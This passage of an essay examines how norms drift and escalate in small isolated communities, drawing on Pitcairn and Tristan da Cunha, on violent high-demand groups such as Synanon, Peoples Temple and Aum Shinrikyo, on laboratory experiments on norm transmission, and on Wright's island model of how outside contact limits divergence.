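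| Pitcairn: Pitkern | 1856 | At most 66 years, under 3 generations | Mixture of founders |
| Pitcairn: Adventism | 1886 | Weeks after the missionary arrived | A visitor |
| Pitcairn: toleration of abuse | 1960s | Unknown, at most about 7 generations | Powerful men and weak supervision |
| Tristan: nobody above anybody else | 1867 | At most 50 years, 2 generations | Founding agreement, departures and shared work |
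| Tristan: recognisably different English | 1961 | Probably between 35 and 144 years | Mixture of founders |
| Tristan: drinking and competitive sport | 2010s | About 50 years after the evacuation | Contact with outsiders |

Most of these times are upper limits, because a norm may have existed for decades before a visitor wrote it down. Persuasive or forceful newcomers, such as Tay and Hill, caused the quickest changes, altering how adults behaved within weeks or months. The new languages could not have formed without children. For the other changes, it is hard to tell how much came from adults changing their minds and how much from children growing up with different rules.

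Accidents mattered a great deal on both islands, mostly by removing people. Violence, drink and illness killed fourteen of Pitcairn's fifteen men within eleven years. Tristan lost about 70 percent of its population in two years, and in 1885 fifteen of its men drowned on their way to trade with a passing ship, leaving only a handful of men. Each time, the survivors became a new and smaller set of founders. In the copying models, by contrast, nobody dies or leaves, and culture drifts steadily as small accidents of imitation add up. Steady drift may well have happened on the islands too, but none of the changes in the table clearly came from it.

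Economic need explains some of Tristan's equality, because people who share boats have good reason to stay friendly. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Pitcairn's islanders also depended on boats and on trade with passing ships, yet they had a magistrate, written laws and a busy court. The difference may go back to the founders, since Tristan began with a voluntary agreement and Pitcairn with fugitives who denied land to some of their companions. Or it may come from the naval captains, who wrote constitutions for Pitcairn and mostly left Tristan alone.

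### Why two islands are weak evidence

With only two islands, we can't choose between such explanations. Pitcairn and Tristan differ in their founders, religion, climate, visitors and luck, and any of these could explain any contrast between them. Comparing Pitcairn with Norfolk is more useful, because a single community split between them, and the two halves then had different visitors.

Pitcairn and Tristan are also famous because they are strange. Mutineers settled Pitcairn, Tristan's first settlers had a utopian charter, and people write books about such places. Lord Howe Island, between Australia and New Zealand, gets much less attention. A few men and their Māori wives settled it in 1834, and it became a fairly ordinary part of New South Wales. An estimate of the speed of cultural change based only on famous islands would probably be too high.

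Settlements that failed are even easier to overlook. Polynesians lived on Pitcairn centuries before the mutineers, but had died out or left by the time the *Bounty* arrived. An American named Jonathan Lambert landed on Tristan with two other men in December 1810, and a fourth soon joined them. Lambert declared himself the owner of the archipelago and renamed it the Islands of Refreshment. By March 1813 only one of the four was still there, and he gave conflicting accounts of what had happened to the others.

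## How closed groups under charismatic leaders escalate their norms

Pitcairn's self-appointed ruler, Joshua Hill, lost power when the Royal Navy removed him. Some groups have a ruler like that from the beginning, and no outside authority intervenes. Sociologists call a group high-demand if it asks for large sacrifices of time, money, relationships or independence and makes leaving difficult. The Hutterites fit this definition, and they have changed slowly. But a few high-demand groups have gone from helping people to attacking them in much less than a lifetime. Their leaders were charismatic, meaning that followers credited them with some special insight or power. These are probably the fastest well-documented changes in a community's moral norms, and most of the people who changed were adults.

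### Four groups that turned violent

Charles Dederich founded Synanon in California in 1958 to treat alcoholics and drug addicts. His three original rules banned drugs, alcohol and violence. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Synanon Church*, addicts could at first return to ordinary life after two years, but around the end of 1968 Synanon began to expect them to stay for good. Around 1975 it began to permit violence against opponents and disloyal members, bought weapons and trained a force called the Imperial Marines. In January 1977 Dederich announced that men who had belonged for five years or more must have vasectomies. That October he told couples to separate and take new partners for three years at a time. *This 1970s Cult Inspired Abusive Teen Rehabilitation Methods Still Used Today* (Carpenter, 2024) recounts that a year later Synanon's supporters put a rattlesnake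 in the mailbox of Paul Morantz, a lawyer who had won a case against the group, and it bit him.

Jim Jones opened Peoples Temple in Indianapolis in 1955, preaching racial equality and later a form of socialism. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Peoples Temple Timeline* records that 140 members moved to California with him in 1965 and others began clearing land in Guyana in 1974. By February 1976 the group was beating its own members. The *Timeline* published by Alternative Considerations of Jonestown and Peoples Temple describes a woman who left secretly that month with welts on her legs from a rubber hose. In November 1978 members killed a visiting congressman and four other people. More than 900 residents of Jonestown, the group's settlement in Guyana, a third of them children, then died in a mass murder and suicide.

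Aum Shinrikyo began in Tokyo in 1984 as a yoga class taught by Shoko Asahara. Japanese courts found that members killed a follower a year before the group lost an election in February 1990, and killed a lawyer, his wife and their baby three months before it. The defeat therefore can't have started the killing, although The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* attributes the group's turn to violence to it. After the election, the group built a weapons laboratory in 1990, sprayed botulinum toxin that turned out to be harmless, and released anthrax in 1993. In March 1995 members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people.

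Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a remote ranch in Oregon in 1981 and built a town, Rajneeshpuram, on it. They professed non-violence. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* describes how dozens of them moved to the nearby town of Antelope from 1982 and took over its council. After opponents blocked Rajneeshpuram's incorporation in late 1983, its leaders set out to win control of the county. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* reports that two county officials who had criticised the group fell seriously ill in 1984, while a third, considered sympathetic, did not. That September more than 700 people caught salmonella, mostly from restaurant salad bars that Rajneesh's followers had contaminated to test a way of keeping voters at home on election day.

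| Group | Size | Isolation | First serious breach | Years from founding | From breach to worst known act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synanon (1958) | Almost 1,700 in 1972 | Own communities and schools | Violence permitted, about 1975 | 17 | 3 years |
| Peoples Temple (1955) | More than 900 at Jonestown | City churches, then a jungle settlement | Beatings, by February 1976 | At most 21 | Under 3 years |
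| Aum Shinrikyo (1984) | About 10,000 in Japan, over 1,000 in communes | Communes, with members cut off from family | Killing of a follower, February 1989 | 5 | 6 years |
| Rajneeshpuram (1981) | A few thousand | Remote ranch | Officials poisoned, August 1984 | 3 | Weeks |

The figures for years before the first breach are mostly upper limits, since earlier violence may have gone unrecorded. Rajneesh had led a movement in India for about a decade before his followers came to Oregon, so his group's three years count only from the founding of the town.

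Total membership overstates how many people changed their norms. EBSCO describes Rajneesh as silent for most of this time, while his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, governed with a tight circle of followers. Most residents seem not to have known about the poisonings. In Aum, too, a small group around Asahara carried out the early murders. In each group, perhaps no more than a few dozen people had come to accept poisoning or murder, so both cases are more relevant to a small team than their size suggests.

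### How one step leads to the next

At Jonestown, Jones held emergency meetings he called White Nights. According to *The Jonestown Re-enactment*, an artist's account, they began as emotional gatherings, became preparations for an attack by mercenaries or the CIA, and later included preparing to die. New World Encyclopedia quotes a former member who recalled queueing for a red drink that Jones had said would kill them within 45 minutes. Everybody drank it, and Jones then told them it had been a test of loyalty. Neither source is very strong, but other survivors also described suicide rehearsals.

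Hardly anyone would have joined the Peoples Temple in Indianapolis if it had asked them to rehearse mass suicide on the first day. People seem to compare each demand with the previous one more than with the rules they originally agreed to. Someone who has gone along with one rehearsal also has to explain, to himself and to everyone else, why he refuses the next.

In *Violence and Religion in Perspective*, Bromley and Melton summarise work by the sociologist Thomas Robbins, who lists irreversible acts and shared risks among the ways unstable groups build commitment. Synanon's vasectomies are one example, and Aum's first murder is another. In Aum, each crime gave the people involved a reason to commit the next. The follower whom its members murdered in 1989 wanted to leave, and he knew that a man had died during harsh training the year before and that leaders had hidden the death.

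Gradual commitment helps explain how people came to do things they would once have refused to do. It doesn't explain which groups go that far, because armies, monasteries and Alcoholics Anonymous also start with small commitments and ask for larger ones.

### When the moderates leave

Heavy demands also change who is in the group. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, modeled religion as a club in which each member benefits when the others take part more fully. Half-hearted members enjoy the company and support but contribute less. If the group bans ordinary pleasures or requires odd clothes, life outside becomes less attractive, so half-hearted members must either commit themselves or leave. The remaining members can be better off despite the restrictions, so rational people might choose a group with strange rules. The finding by Sosis and Bressler that more demanding religious communes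 lasted longer fits this theory.

The people who leave may be the ones who would have objected to the next demand. Suppose ten members each have a score for how willing they are to use force against a critic, from 0 (never) to 10 (readily). Those at 5 or above would vote to use force. Anyone more than 1.5 points below the group's average feels out of place and leaves.

| Stage | Members' positions | Average | Votes for force |
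|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 4.0 | 4 of 10 |
| After two leave | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 4.6 | 4 of 8 |
| After two more leave | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 5.2 | 4 of 6 |

The group has gone from rejecting force to approving it, although nobody has changed their mind. The first two departures raised the average enough to make the two members at 3 uncomfortable, so they left too, and then the process stopped. Departures alone could not take the group past 7, the position of its most extreme founding member.

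In February 1976 Synanon's leader, Charles Dederich, decided to "shake off the uncommitted", and the group lost about a third of its members in less than three years. If members' acceptance of violence followed a bell curve and the least accepting third left, the average would rise by about half a standard deviation. That is a substantial shift, but Synanon had begun to permit violence the year before Dederich's decision. The departures therefore can't have caused the first step, though they may have made later ones easier.

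A team that nobody can leave would keep its moderates, which gives some protection against escalation. But if they stop speaking up, the effect on discussion is much the same as if they had left.

### Leaders, information and enemies

Synanon used peer pressure, which holds Hutterites to old rules, to enforce new ones. Members met in groups of ten to fifteen for what they called the Game, in which they attacked each other verbally for about three hours. The typical resident played three or four times a week. Several players could agree beforehand to turn on one person, and the rest then joined in. Outside the Game, everyone was supposed to be cheerful and helpful. People who complied with the norms set in these sessions gained prestige and better jobs. Members could be brutally frank during the Game, but anyone who doubted a new rule risked having the whole room defend it against them.

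Unlike a bishop, whose authority comes from his office, a charismatic leader has authority only while followers believe in him, which can give him a reason to keep changing the rules. *New Religious Movements*, an encyclopedia entry on violence, describes leaders who change doctrines, demand more sacrifice, create crises and suppress dissent to keep members dependent on them. Many also withdraw from their followers to seem mysterious, and then hear less about what is going wrong. The group also becomes vulnerable to whatever happens to its leader. Jones was taking large amounts of barbiturates and other drugs in his last years, and hundreds of people had no way to overrule him. Such a group resembles the drift models in which everyone copies one teacher, except that the leader also punishes people who don't copy him.

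Isolation makes it harder for members to check what a leader tells them about the outside world. Jones told residents of Jonestown that attackers would torture anyone they captured, which made suicide seem less bad than capture. Cimino (2002), in *Violence and new religions*, reports sociologist David Bromley's view that violence is hard to predict from objective measures, partly because it depends on whether a group believes it is under attack. Such beliefs can also become true. Beatings at Peoples Temple drove members out, and former members and relatives campaigned to journalists and politicians, which brought the congressman to Jonestown.

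Groups can also escalate without an outside threat. The 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American group with beliefs about UFOs, killed themselves in 1997. Robert Balch and David Taylor, who had studied the group almost from its beginning in 1975, concluded that the plan had developed slowly over two decades without outside provocation.

### How often groups escalate

Like the famous islands, these groups are a biased sample. To judge how likely escalation is, we need to know what share of all comparable groups escalate.

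The best available count for lethal violence is in *New Religious Movements*. It reports fewer than two dozen groups involved in homicides or suicides with multiple deaths since the 1970s, and over 2,000 religious groups in the United States, which gives a rate of at most about 1.2 percent. But only half of the 2,000 date from after 1960, and if those are the right comparison, the rate could be 2.4 percent. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* cites a narrower count of about 1,500 American groups, half of them unconventional. Counting only the unconventional groups would raise the rate to about 3 percent.

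None of these figures is a proper rate, because the well-known cases include groups in Japan, Switzerland and Uganda, while the denominators cover only the United States and leave out groups that have dissolved. Counting only multiple deaths also misses a lot of violence. Nobody died in Synanon's rattlesnake attack or the salad bar poisonings in Oregon, so two of the four groups above might not count as violent.

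Counting abuse gives a higher figure. Harvey, in *Abuse in New Religious Movements*, examined about 200 groups that Inform, a British charity that researches minority religions, had marked for abuse in its database. That is about 8 percent of the 2,372 minority religions and affiliates that Newcombe and Harvey (2021), in *Inform*, report for the database. Many of the abuse records are allegations from the media, and one abusive member doesn't mean that a group's norms have changed. But Inform may know too little about many other groups to have recorded abuse in them.

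So perhaps 1 to 3 percent of new religious groups have been involved in deaths on this scale over about three decades, and several times as many face allegations of abuse. Many new religious groups are open and undemanding, and their members live at home, so the rate is probably higher for sealed groups with one dominant leader, but nobody has counted these groups.

### The dispute over brainwashing

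Some psychologists and counsellors explain these cases by brainwashing, the idea that a group can override a person's judgement through isolation, confession and control of information. Robert Lifton developed the most influential version from his work on "thought reform" in the 1950s. Most sociologists of religion reject the brainwashing explanation. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reviewed the competing theories of why people join, and she later called brainwashing "little more than a metaphor" that expresses distaste without explaining conversion. Sociologists point out that most groups lose members at a high rate, which would be unlikely if the groups could control minds.

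Sociologists also stress that members had their own reasons for what they did. The religious studies scholar Rebecca Moore wrote *Understanding Jonestown and Peoples Temple* partly to explain what members believed. Many had joined an interracial community that fed and housed people, and they saw giving it up as a betrayal. But members' reasons can't explain the deaths of the children, who had no real choice. Harvey, who comes from the sociological side, notes that her field long neglected former members' testimony.

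High turnover is evidence against a brainwashing technique that works on everybody. But it can also make selection look like brainwashing, because an observer who meets only the devoted few who stayed may overestimate how much the group changed them. Some members may also obey without agreeing. For both reasons, a group's behaviour can escalate faster than its members' values change.

### What separates the groups that escalated

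No single trait identifies the dangerous groups. Seventh-day Adventists and Jehovah's Witnesses expect the end of the world, and Billy Graham was highly charismatic, yet none of them turned to violence. Researchers therefore look at combinations of traits, and they disagree about whether the main cause lies inside the group or in its conflict with outsiders. An armed raid by federal agents contributed heavily to the deaths at the Branch Davidians' home near Waco, Texas, in 1993, whereas the members of Heaven's Gate seem to have killed themselves without provocation from outsiders.

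The most systematic comparison is *Triggers of Violence in New Religious Movements* (2012), a master's thesis by Taylor and Struve, two American air force officers. Taylor and Struve scored eight violent groups and about 44 non-violent ones from 0 to 5 on ten traits. The violent groups scored much higher on strict rules (3.9 against 0.9), apocalyptic teaching (3.8 against 0.8) and isolation (3.6 against 0.8). Government repression didn't differ significantly between the violent and non-violent groups.

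These scores are subjective, and Taylor and Struve set their scale using groups they already knew had been violent. They also excluded offshoots of existing religions and groups founded before 1945. This removed strict, isolated but peaceful communities such as the Hutterites, which made strictness look more dangerous than it is.

Seven of the violent groups clustered with about seven similar non-violent ones, so Taylor and Struve inferred that a group with this profile has a 50 percent chance of turning violent. (They give six non-violent groups in one place, but their percentages imply seven.) That would hold only if violent groups were as common in the world as in their sample. If 2 percent of all groups turn violent, the chance for a group with this profile is about 10 percent.

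Comparing the groups within this cluster is more informative, because they resemble each other. Strict rules were equally common in the violent and nonviolent groups. Six of the violent groups and four of the others were isolated, and leaders had absolute authority in five of the violent groups and three of the others. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In *Sources of Volatility in Religious Movements*, Robbins likewise concludes that no one can predict from the known risk factors which groups will turn violent.

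How a conflict unfolds may matter more than a group's traits. Bromley and Melton mention the Church Universal and Triumphant, whose growing tension with federal authorities ended in negotiation, and The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, which surrendered after a confrontation with federal agents. Stuart Wright argues that go-betweens help by discouraging the state from acting aggressively and convincing the group that it can defend itself in court. This is plausible but rests on a handful of cases, and the groups that negotiated may have been less extreme to begin with.

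## Do arbitrary norms survive when members are replaced?

Most residents of Jonestown died on the same day as their leader, so nobody knows whether his rules would have outlived him. Psychologists can test on a small scale whether norms outlast the people who started them. They introduce an odd norm into a group of strangers, replace the members one at a time until none of the original members are left, and check whether the group still follows it.

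### A light that doesn't move

The method grew out of an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light in a completely dark room seems to wander. People have nothing nearby to help them judge how far it moves. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, Sherif (1935) tested 19 people alone and asked each to estimate the movement 100 times. Each person settled on a typical distance, but these ranged from 0.36 to 9.62 inches across people.

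Other participants called out their estimates in groups of two or three. In one trio, two people's typical estimates were 6.84 inches apart when they judged alone, but only 0.08 inches apart by their third session together. People who first saw the light in a group agreed almost at once. They mostly kept the group's estimate when they judged alone on a later day, so they evidently hadn't agreed just to be polite. Of the eight who began in pairs, seven changed their estimates by less than 0.4 inches and the other by about an inch.

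### How long a planted estimate lasts

In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell added replacement to this experiment. They filled most of the places in a group with confederates, who pretended to be ordinary participants and gave exaggerated estimates. The real participants went along with them. The researchers then replaced the confederates one by one with new people, and later replaced those people too. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that clear traces of the exaggeration remained for about four or five replacements after the last confederate had left. After that, the groups' estimates were much like those of people who had never heard the exaggerated ones.

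A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose three confederates and one real participant make up a group of four. Each new member's estimate is a compromise between what the other three say and what the newcomer sees:

newcomer's exaggeration = w × average exaggeration of the other three

where w is the weight that newcomers give to the group. If nobody changes their estimate after joining, the exaggeration fades like this:

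| Weight on the group (w) | Exaggeration left when the last confederate goes | Left after five more replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 7% |
| 80% | 70% | 41% |
| 95% | 92% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Jacobs and Campbell's result suggests that newcomers give the others' judgements a weight somewhere between 50 and 80 percent, though this depends on how small a trace of the norm their statistics could detect. The norm lasts indefinitely only if newcomers completely ignore what they see themselves. Otherwise each newcomer brings the group a little closer to ordinary judgement, even if they mostly defer to the others.

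The groups returned to the ordinary illusion, because every newcomer brought it into the room. People often describe this result as a return to reality, but the light never moved. Newcomers therefore seem to pull a group towards whatever the newcomers would have thought on their own. Recruits from a team's parent population will tend to pull it back towards that population's norms, a correction that a team that never recruits doesn't get.

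MacNeil and Sherif varied how far the planted estimate was from ordinary judgement, and reported in 1976 that the more arbitrary norms decayed faster. A larger exaggeration would lose more inches with each replacement even if newcomers gave it the same weight, so faster decay alone doesn't show that they gave less weight to estimates that looked absurd.

### Norms that newcomers have no reason to resist

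Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary tradition, and that any belief that lasts must have some value of its own. Karl Weick and David Gilfillan tested this in 1971 by teaching groups different strategies for the same task. Caldwell and Eve (2014) report in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* that groups passed on an effective strategy faithfully over several generations of members, but soon abandoned a more complicated one. The strategy that lasted was arbitrary in the sense that others would have worked too, but it took no extra effort to follow. Newcomers weren't inclined to do anything else, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. A norm can therefore last without being better than the alternatives, as long as it isn't noticeably worse.

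Lynne Zucker showed in 1977 that the setting also matters. She repeated the light experiment but told some participants they were working in an organization, and in one version the person whose estimates they heard held a titled post. In these settings, the exaggeration passed to newcomers more faithfully. Mesoudi and Whiten suggest that people conform more when they think of themselves as members of a group. Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, argues instead that people accept a practice as a fact when it belongs to a formal role rather than a particular person, so newcomers learn it without asking for reasons. Zucker's explanation seems more likely for this experiment, because strangers in a laboratory have little reason to feel loyal to a group. Her explanation also implies that punishing people for breaking a rule can weaken the rule, because the punishment suggests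 that there is an attractive alternative.

### Anagrams, advice and myths

*Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which groups developed their own traditions. The researchers ran 18 sessions with 278 students. In each session, a group of four chose together between solving anagrams on red or blue cards. Solving a red one earned each member 10 cents, while solving a blue one earned each member 25 cents but made the group sit through a time-out. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, so all the founders had gone after 48 minutes. Sessions lasted 10 to 15 of these 12-minute generations.

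Groups took about a minute to solve an anagram, so a group that always chose red could expect to earn about $1.20 per person in 12 minutes. Its potential earnings from blue depended on the length of the time-out, which stayed the same throughout a session.

| Time-out after blue | Expected pay from only blue | Measured gain from red over blue | Variation in pay explained by colour | What the groups did |
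|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1.50 | −14 cents | 6% | Leaned slightly towards blue, with frequent swings |
| 2 minutes | $1.00 | 25 cents | 8% | Mostly chose red, but two sessions later swung towards blue |
| 3 minutes | $0.75 | 52 cents | 44% | All six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation |

The payoff strengthened a tradition mainly by being easy to notice. Groups sometimes got stuck on an anagram for several minutes, and when the time-out was short, these delays affected their pay much more than their choice of colour did. With a three-minute time-out, the time lost by choosing blue was hard to miss.

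The groups began instructing newcomers almost immediately, partly because they couldn't continue until all four members agreed on a colour. Most of the advice was accurate, for example that blue paid more but led to a time-out. For every 64 accurate statements, newcomers heard roughly eight myths and one command. A typical myth was that time-outs lasted five minutes, and a typical command was "Just choose red". Myths made up 10 percent of the advice when time-outs lasted two or three minutes, but 4 percent when they lasted one minute.

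Baum and colleagues suggest that members of groups with strong traditions may have exaggerated the length of time-outs to get newcomers to comply faster, though the researchers didn't record whether newcomers resisted. A simpler explanation is that members didn't know how long a time-out lasted, because few people in a group that almost never chose blue had sat through one. Some groups prevented this by choosing the unpopular colour once to show a newcomer what happened.

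Groups didn't always abandon bad traditions. In two pilot sessions with two-minute time-outs, the groups chose only blue anagrams, although red would have paid about 20 percent more. The experimenter eventually made them solve some red ones, but most members didn't notice that no time-out followed, and the groups went straight back to blue. At other times, one observant person worked out the payoffs and started a tradition of accurate advice. Several groups also began rearranging letters on paper, but the habit died out after a few generations because it seldom helped.

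Spoken advice seems to preserve a convention better than a record of earlier choices does. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher in which two players earned money only if they chose the same option, but each preferred a different one. Successive pairs who received advice from the previous pair kept the same convention for long periods, with occasional sudden changes. Pairs who saw only a history of earlier choices and payoffs kept fluctuating.

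### Towers made of spaghetti

People can use results to correct a norm only if they can tell how well they are doing. In *Conservatism in Laboratory Microsocieties*, Caldwell and Millen (2010) asked 200 people, in chains of ten, to build the tallest tower they could from raw spaghetti and modelling clay. Each person watched earlier members of the chain for five minutes and then built for five. In half the chains, the experimenter measured each tower as soon as it was finished. In the others, the experimenter moved it to a table in front of a fan and waited five minutes before measuring it, so builders couldn't be sure which designs would succeed.

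Towers grew steadily taller along the chains when builders got their result immediately, but there was only weak evidence of improvement when they had to wait. Each chain also tended to develop its own style of tower, especially when the measurement came later. That may be because uncertain builders copied more, or because the fan made everyone favour a few sturdy designs.

Caldwell and Eve removed the fan and changed only what people believed. They started 20 chains of five people with photographs of either a square tower or a three-legged one. Participants in half the chains heard that their towers would have to survive structural tests before the final measurement, but the experimenter just sat beside each tower without touching it. The last three people in each chain never saw the original photographs. Even so, those who expected the tests shared about 2.2 of four possible features with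 the original design, compared with about 1.3 for the others, whose towers no longer resembled it more than the alternative. (These figures leave out two chains whose members probably didn't believe in the tests, but including them didn't change which results were significant.)

The square design was worse. Towers in chains that started with it averaged 39 centimetres, compared with 54 for the three-legged design, but people copied both equally well. A poor norm can therefore last longer because people think they can't predict what changing it would do, even when they could. Caldwell and Eve still expected the original designs' influence to disappear within another few generations, so uncertainty slowed the decay but probably wouldn't have stopped it.

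These results seem to conflict with the anagram experiment, in which groups drifted most when the payoffs were hard to detect. This may be because experimenting was riskier for the tower builders. A group that tried the other colour risked a few cents and could switch back at the next anagram, whereas a builder had one tower and would lose money if it collapsed. So uncertainty helps to preserve a norm if breaking it looks risky, but people may abandon a norm out of boredom if breaking it looks harmless.

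### How conventions form and how a minority overturns them

Some norms are worth following only because other people follow them. To study how such conventions form, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli paired people online in a 2015 study and asked each pair to name the face in a photograph. Both players earned money if they typed the same name. They then changed partners and tried again, without seeing what the whole group was doing. When anyone could be paired with anyone else, a single name spread through the group. When people met only their neighbours in a network, different parts of the network settled on different names.

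In 2018 Centola and three colleagues tested how many people it takes to overturn a convention. They let groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name, then added confederates who always used a different one. Most of the others switched when confederates made up about a quarter of the group, but smaller minorities generally failed.

A person who meets mostly users of the old name can still switch, because people go by recent experience, which is a small sample. Suppose someone uses whichever name she heard most often in her last twelve games. If 15 percent of her partners use the new name, it will be in the majority in about one of every 1,500 samples. If 25 percent use it, that rises to about one in 70. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everybody else, so with enough confederates the change becomes self-sustaining.

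In a team of ten, three determined members would be above this threshold and two would be slightly below it. But the threshold isn't always a quarter. If only a quarter of a player's partners used the new name, and she chose the name she had heard most in her last fifty games, she would almost never switch to it. The players also had no reason to prefer one name to another and lost money whenever they failed to match, so a minority would probably need to be larger to overturn a rule that people believed in.

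### From estimates to moral values

None of these tasks asked people to give up anything they cared about. Few adults would change their views on honesty as easily as a student agrees that a light moved a long way or chooses red for an hour. Participants may also be unusually eager to get the answer right for a scientist. In *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, Sherif reported that telling someone "you are underestimating the distances" could raise his typical estimate from about three inches to five or six.

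People also come to moral questions with opinions they have held for decades. In Sherif's first experiments, people who had first judged the light alone agreed less closely with their groups than people who began in a group. Adult recruits should therefore resist a strange moral norm more than participants resisted a strange estimate, and bring the group back to ordinary values in fewer replacements. Children have fewer opinions of their own, which may be why John Adams could pass his rules to a whole generation on Pitcairn, although he was the only man left to teach them.

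Real groups, however, enforce their values, whereas nobody in the laboratory punished a participant for giving a low estimate. Sherif argued in *On the Relevance of Social Psychology* that groups tolerate the least deviation on matters vital to their goals, their members' loyalty or their survival. A newcomer who faces losing friends or a job may go along with a norm for years. A real group could therefore keep a moral rule much longer than a laboratory group keeps an exaggerated estimate, though some members might follow it only in public.

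Chester Insko and his colleagues' experiments in the early 1980s probably come closest to testing moral norms. Groups made different kinds of paper models, which were worth more when combined with those of other groups. Some groups could trade freely, and they developed a rule that the longest-serving member should lead, which newcomers learned and passed on. In other sessions, one group could confiscate what the others had made, and the victims responded with strikes, slowdowns and sabotage. These norms concerned authority and fair treatment, and they survived as members were replaced. But they served the groups' interests, so they don't show how long a harmful or pointless moral rule would last.

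The distinction between norms that people can check and norms they can't should apply outside the laboratory, even if the number of replacements doesn't. If the eight colleagues in the other building believed that the post left at five when it left at four, a new recruit would soon miss it and correct them. She would find it much harder to show that they were wrong to believe that juniors shouldn't contradict their seniors. Mistakes that juniors had noticed but kept to themselves would look like bad luck, and she could lose her job if she tested the rule by speaking up.

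## How much outside contact prevents divergence?

A recruit brings outside norms into a group once, and then starts learning the group's own. Regular contact with outsiders could keep bringing in outside norms without anyone joining, if members copy some of what they see outsiders do. The geneticist Sewall Wright modeled how much migration between small animal populations is needed to limit drift, and his model needs only one change to apply to habits. It doesn't cover groups under steady pressure in one direction, where contact has less effect.

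### Wright's island model

Suppose the team of ten still copies at random, but each act of copying now has a chance m, the contact rate, of copying an outsider. The outsiders are so numerous that their own habits don't drift, and the team meets a fair sample of them. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (Mesoudi 2018) applies this model to culture, with contact coming from migrants rather than conversations. On average, each round removes a share m of any difference between the team and the outsiders, so a contact rate of 10 percent removes a tenth of it.

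Chance keeps reopening it. Let F be the cultural F_ST of many such teams. In this model, F is the chance that two members share a habit because both got it from the same source inside the team. For that to happen, both must have copied insiders in the latest round, which has probability x = (1 − m)². Then either they copied the same person, with probability 1/N, or they copied two people who already shared an inside source, which has probability F. So

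F = x[1/N + (1 − 1/N)F]

and therefore

F = x / (N − (N − 1)x)

| Contact rate (m) | F for teams of 10 | F for groups of 500 | Typical gap between a team of 10 and outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 points |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.09 | 46 points |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.008 | 30 points |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.004 | 24 points |
| 41% | 0.05 | 0.001 | 19 points |

The last column is for a habit that half of all outsiders have. Even among ten people picked at random, the share with the habit would typically differ from 50 percent by 16 percentage points, so at 41 percent contact most of the gap between the team and outsiders comes from the team's small size.

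When the contact rate is low, F is close to 1/(1 + 2Nm). This approximation is good enough for ten people at 10 percent contact, where it gives 0.33 instead of 0.30. When contact is heavy, its estimate of the contact needed is far too high. To hold F to 0.05 in the same group, the exact formula gives a contact rate of 41 percent, while the approximation gives 95 percent, a rate at which members would hardly ever copy each other.

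Geneticists use 4Nm in the shortcut instead of 2Nm because most animals carry two copies of each gene, so N animals drift like 2N people copying a habit. If one migrant arrives per generation, Nm is 1 and F is about 0.2, whatever the size of the population. A larger population drifts more slowly, but one migrant is also a smaller share of it, and these effects cancel. Conservation biologists turned this into a rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from drifting too far. The rule depends on accepting an F of 0.2, which is an arbitrary threshold. For habits, one act of outside copying per round gives an F of about 1/3, and it takes about two to reach 0.2.

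Contact also limits the share of a group's habits that are its own inventions. If each member has a 1 percent chance of inventing something whenever they don't copy an outsider, a group with no contact eventually replaces everything it started with. With 10 percent contact, the share of home-made habits levels off at about 8 percent for a group of any size, because most chains of copying lead back to an outsider before they reach an invention made inside the group.

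m is harder to estimate for a real group. The SIRIUS-19 crew's calls to mission control fell from 11 hours to 77 minutes per ten days. If the six crew members talked among themselves for four hours a day (a guess), calls made up 22 percent of their conversation at first and 3 percent at the end. Using those percentages as m, F for a group of six would be 0.21 at first and 0.72 at the end. But people can talk about something like a valve without copying anything from each other, and the call totals leave out video messages.

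### When something pushes the group one way

Drift has no preferred direction, whereas a persuasive leader or a one-sided discussion does. Suppose something moves the team's average answer on a 100-point scale by b points per copying round, and contact then removes a share m of the total displacement. If the displacement is d before the round, it is (1 − m)(d + b) afterwards. It stops growing when

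d = b(1 − m)/m

With a push of 1 point and 10 percent contact, the team settles 9 points away from the parent population. It gets halfway there in about seven rounds and then slows down.

Contact can't remove the displacement entirely, because its pull is proportional to the team's distance from outsiders. A team that agrees with outsiders feels no pull, so the push moves it away until the two are equally strong. Keeping the team within 1 point of outsiders would require half of all copying to come from outside. At 1 percent contact, the balance point is 99 points away, which is practically no limit.

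The one-migrant rule therefore doesn't work against a push. For a group of 500, one act of outside copying per round is a contact rate of 0.2 percent. That is enough to hold F to a third when the change is drift, but under a push of 1 point the group would move past the end of the scale. Large groups drift less, but they need the same contact rate as small ones to resist a push.

### How different real populations are

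We can also compare these results with measured values of cultural F_ST. In 2009, Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated it between neighbouring countries, using answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll on beliefs and behaviour. It averaged about 0.08, more than ten times the genetic F_ST.

*Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) used later rounds of the survey, with 170,247 respondents in 80 countries. Cultural distance from the United States was 0.026 for Canada, 0.080 for Germany, 0.150 for China and 0.234 for Egypt. Regions within the United States differed by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.11 for regions of India.

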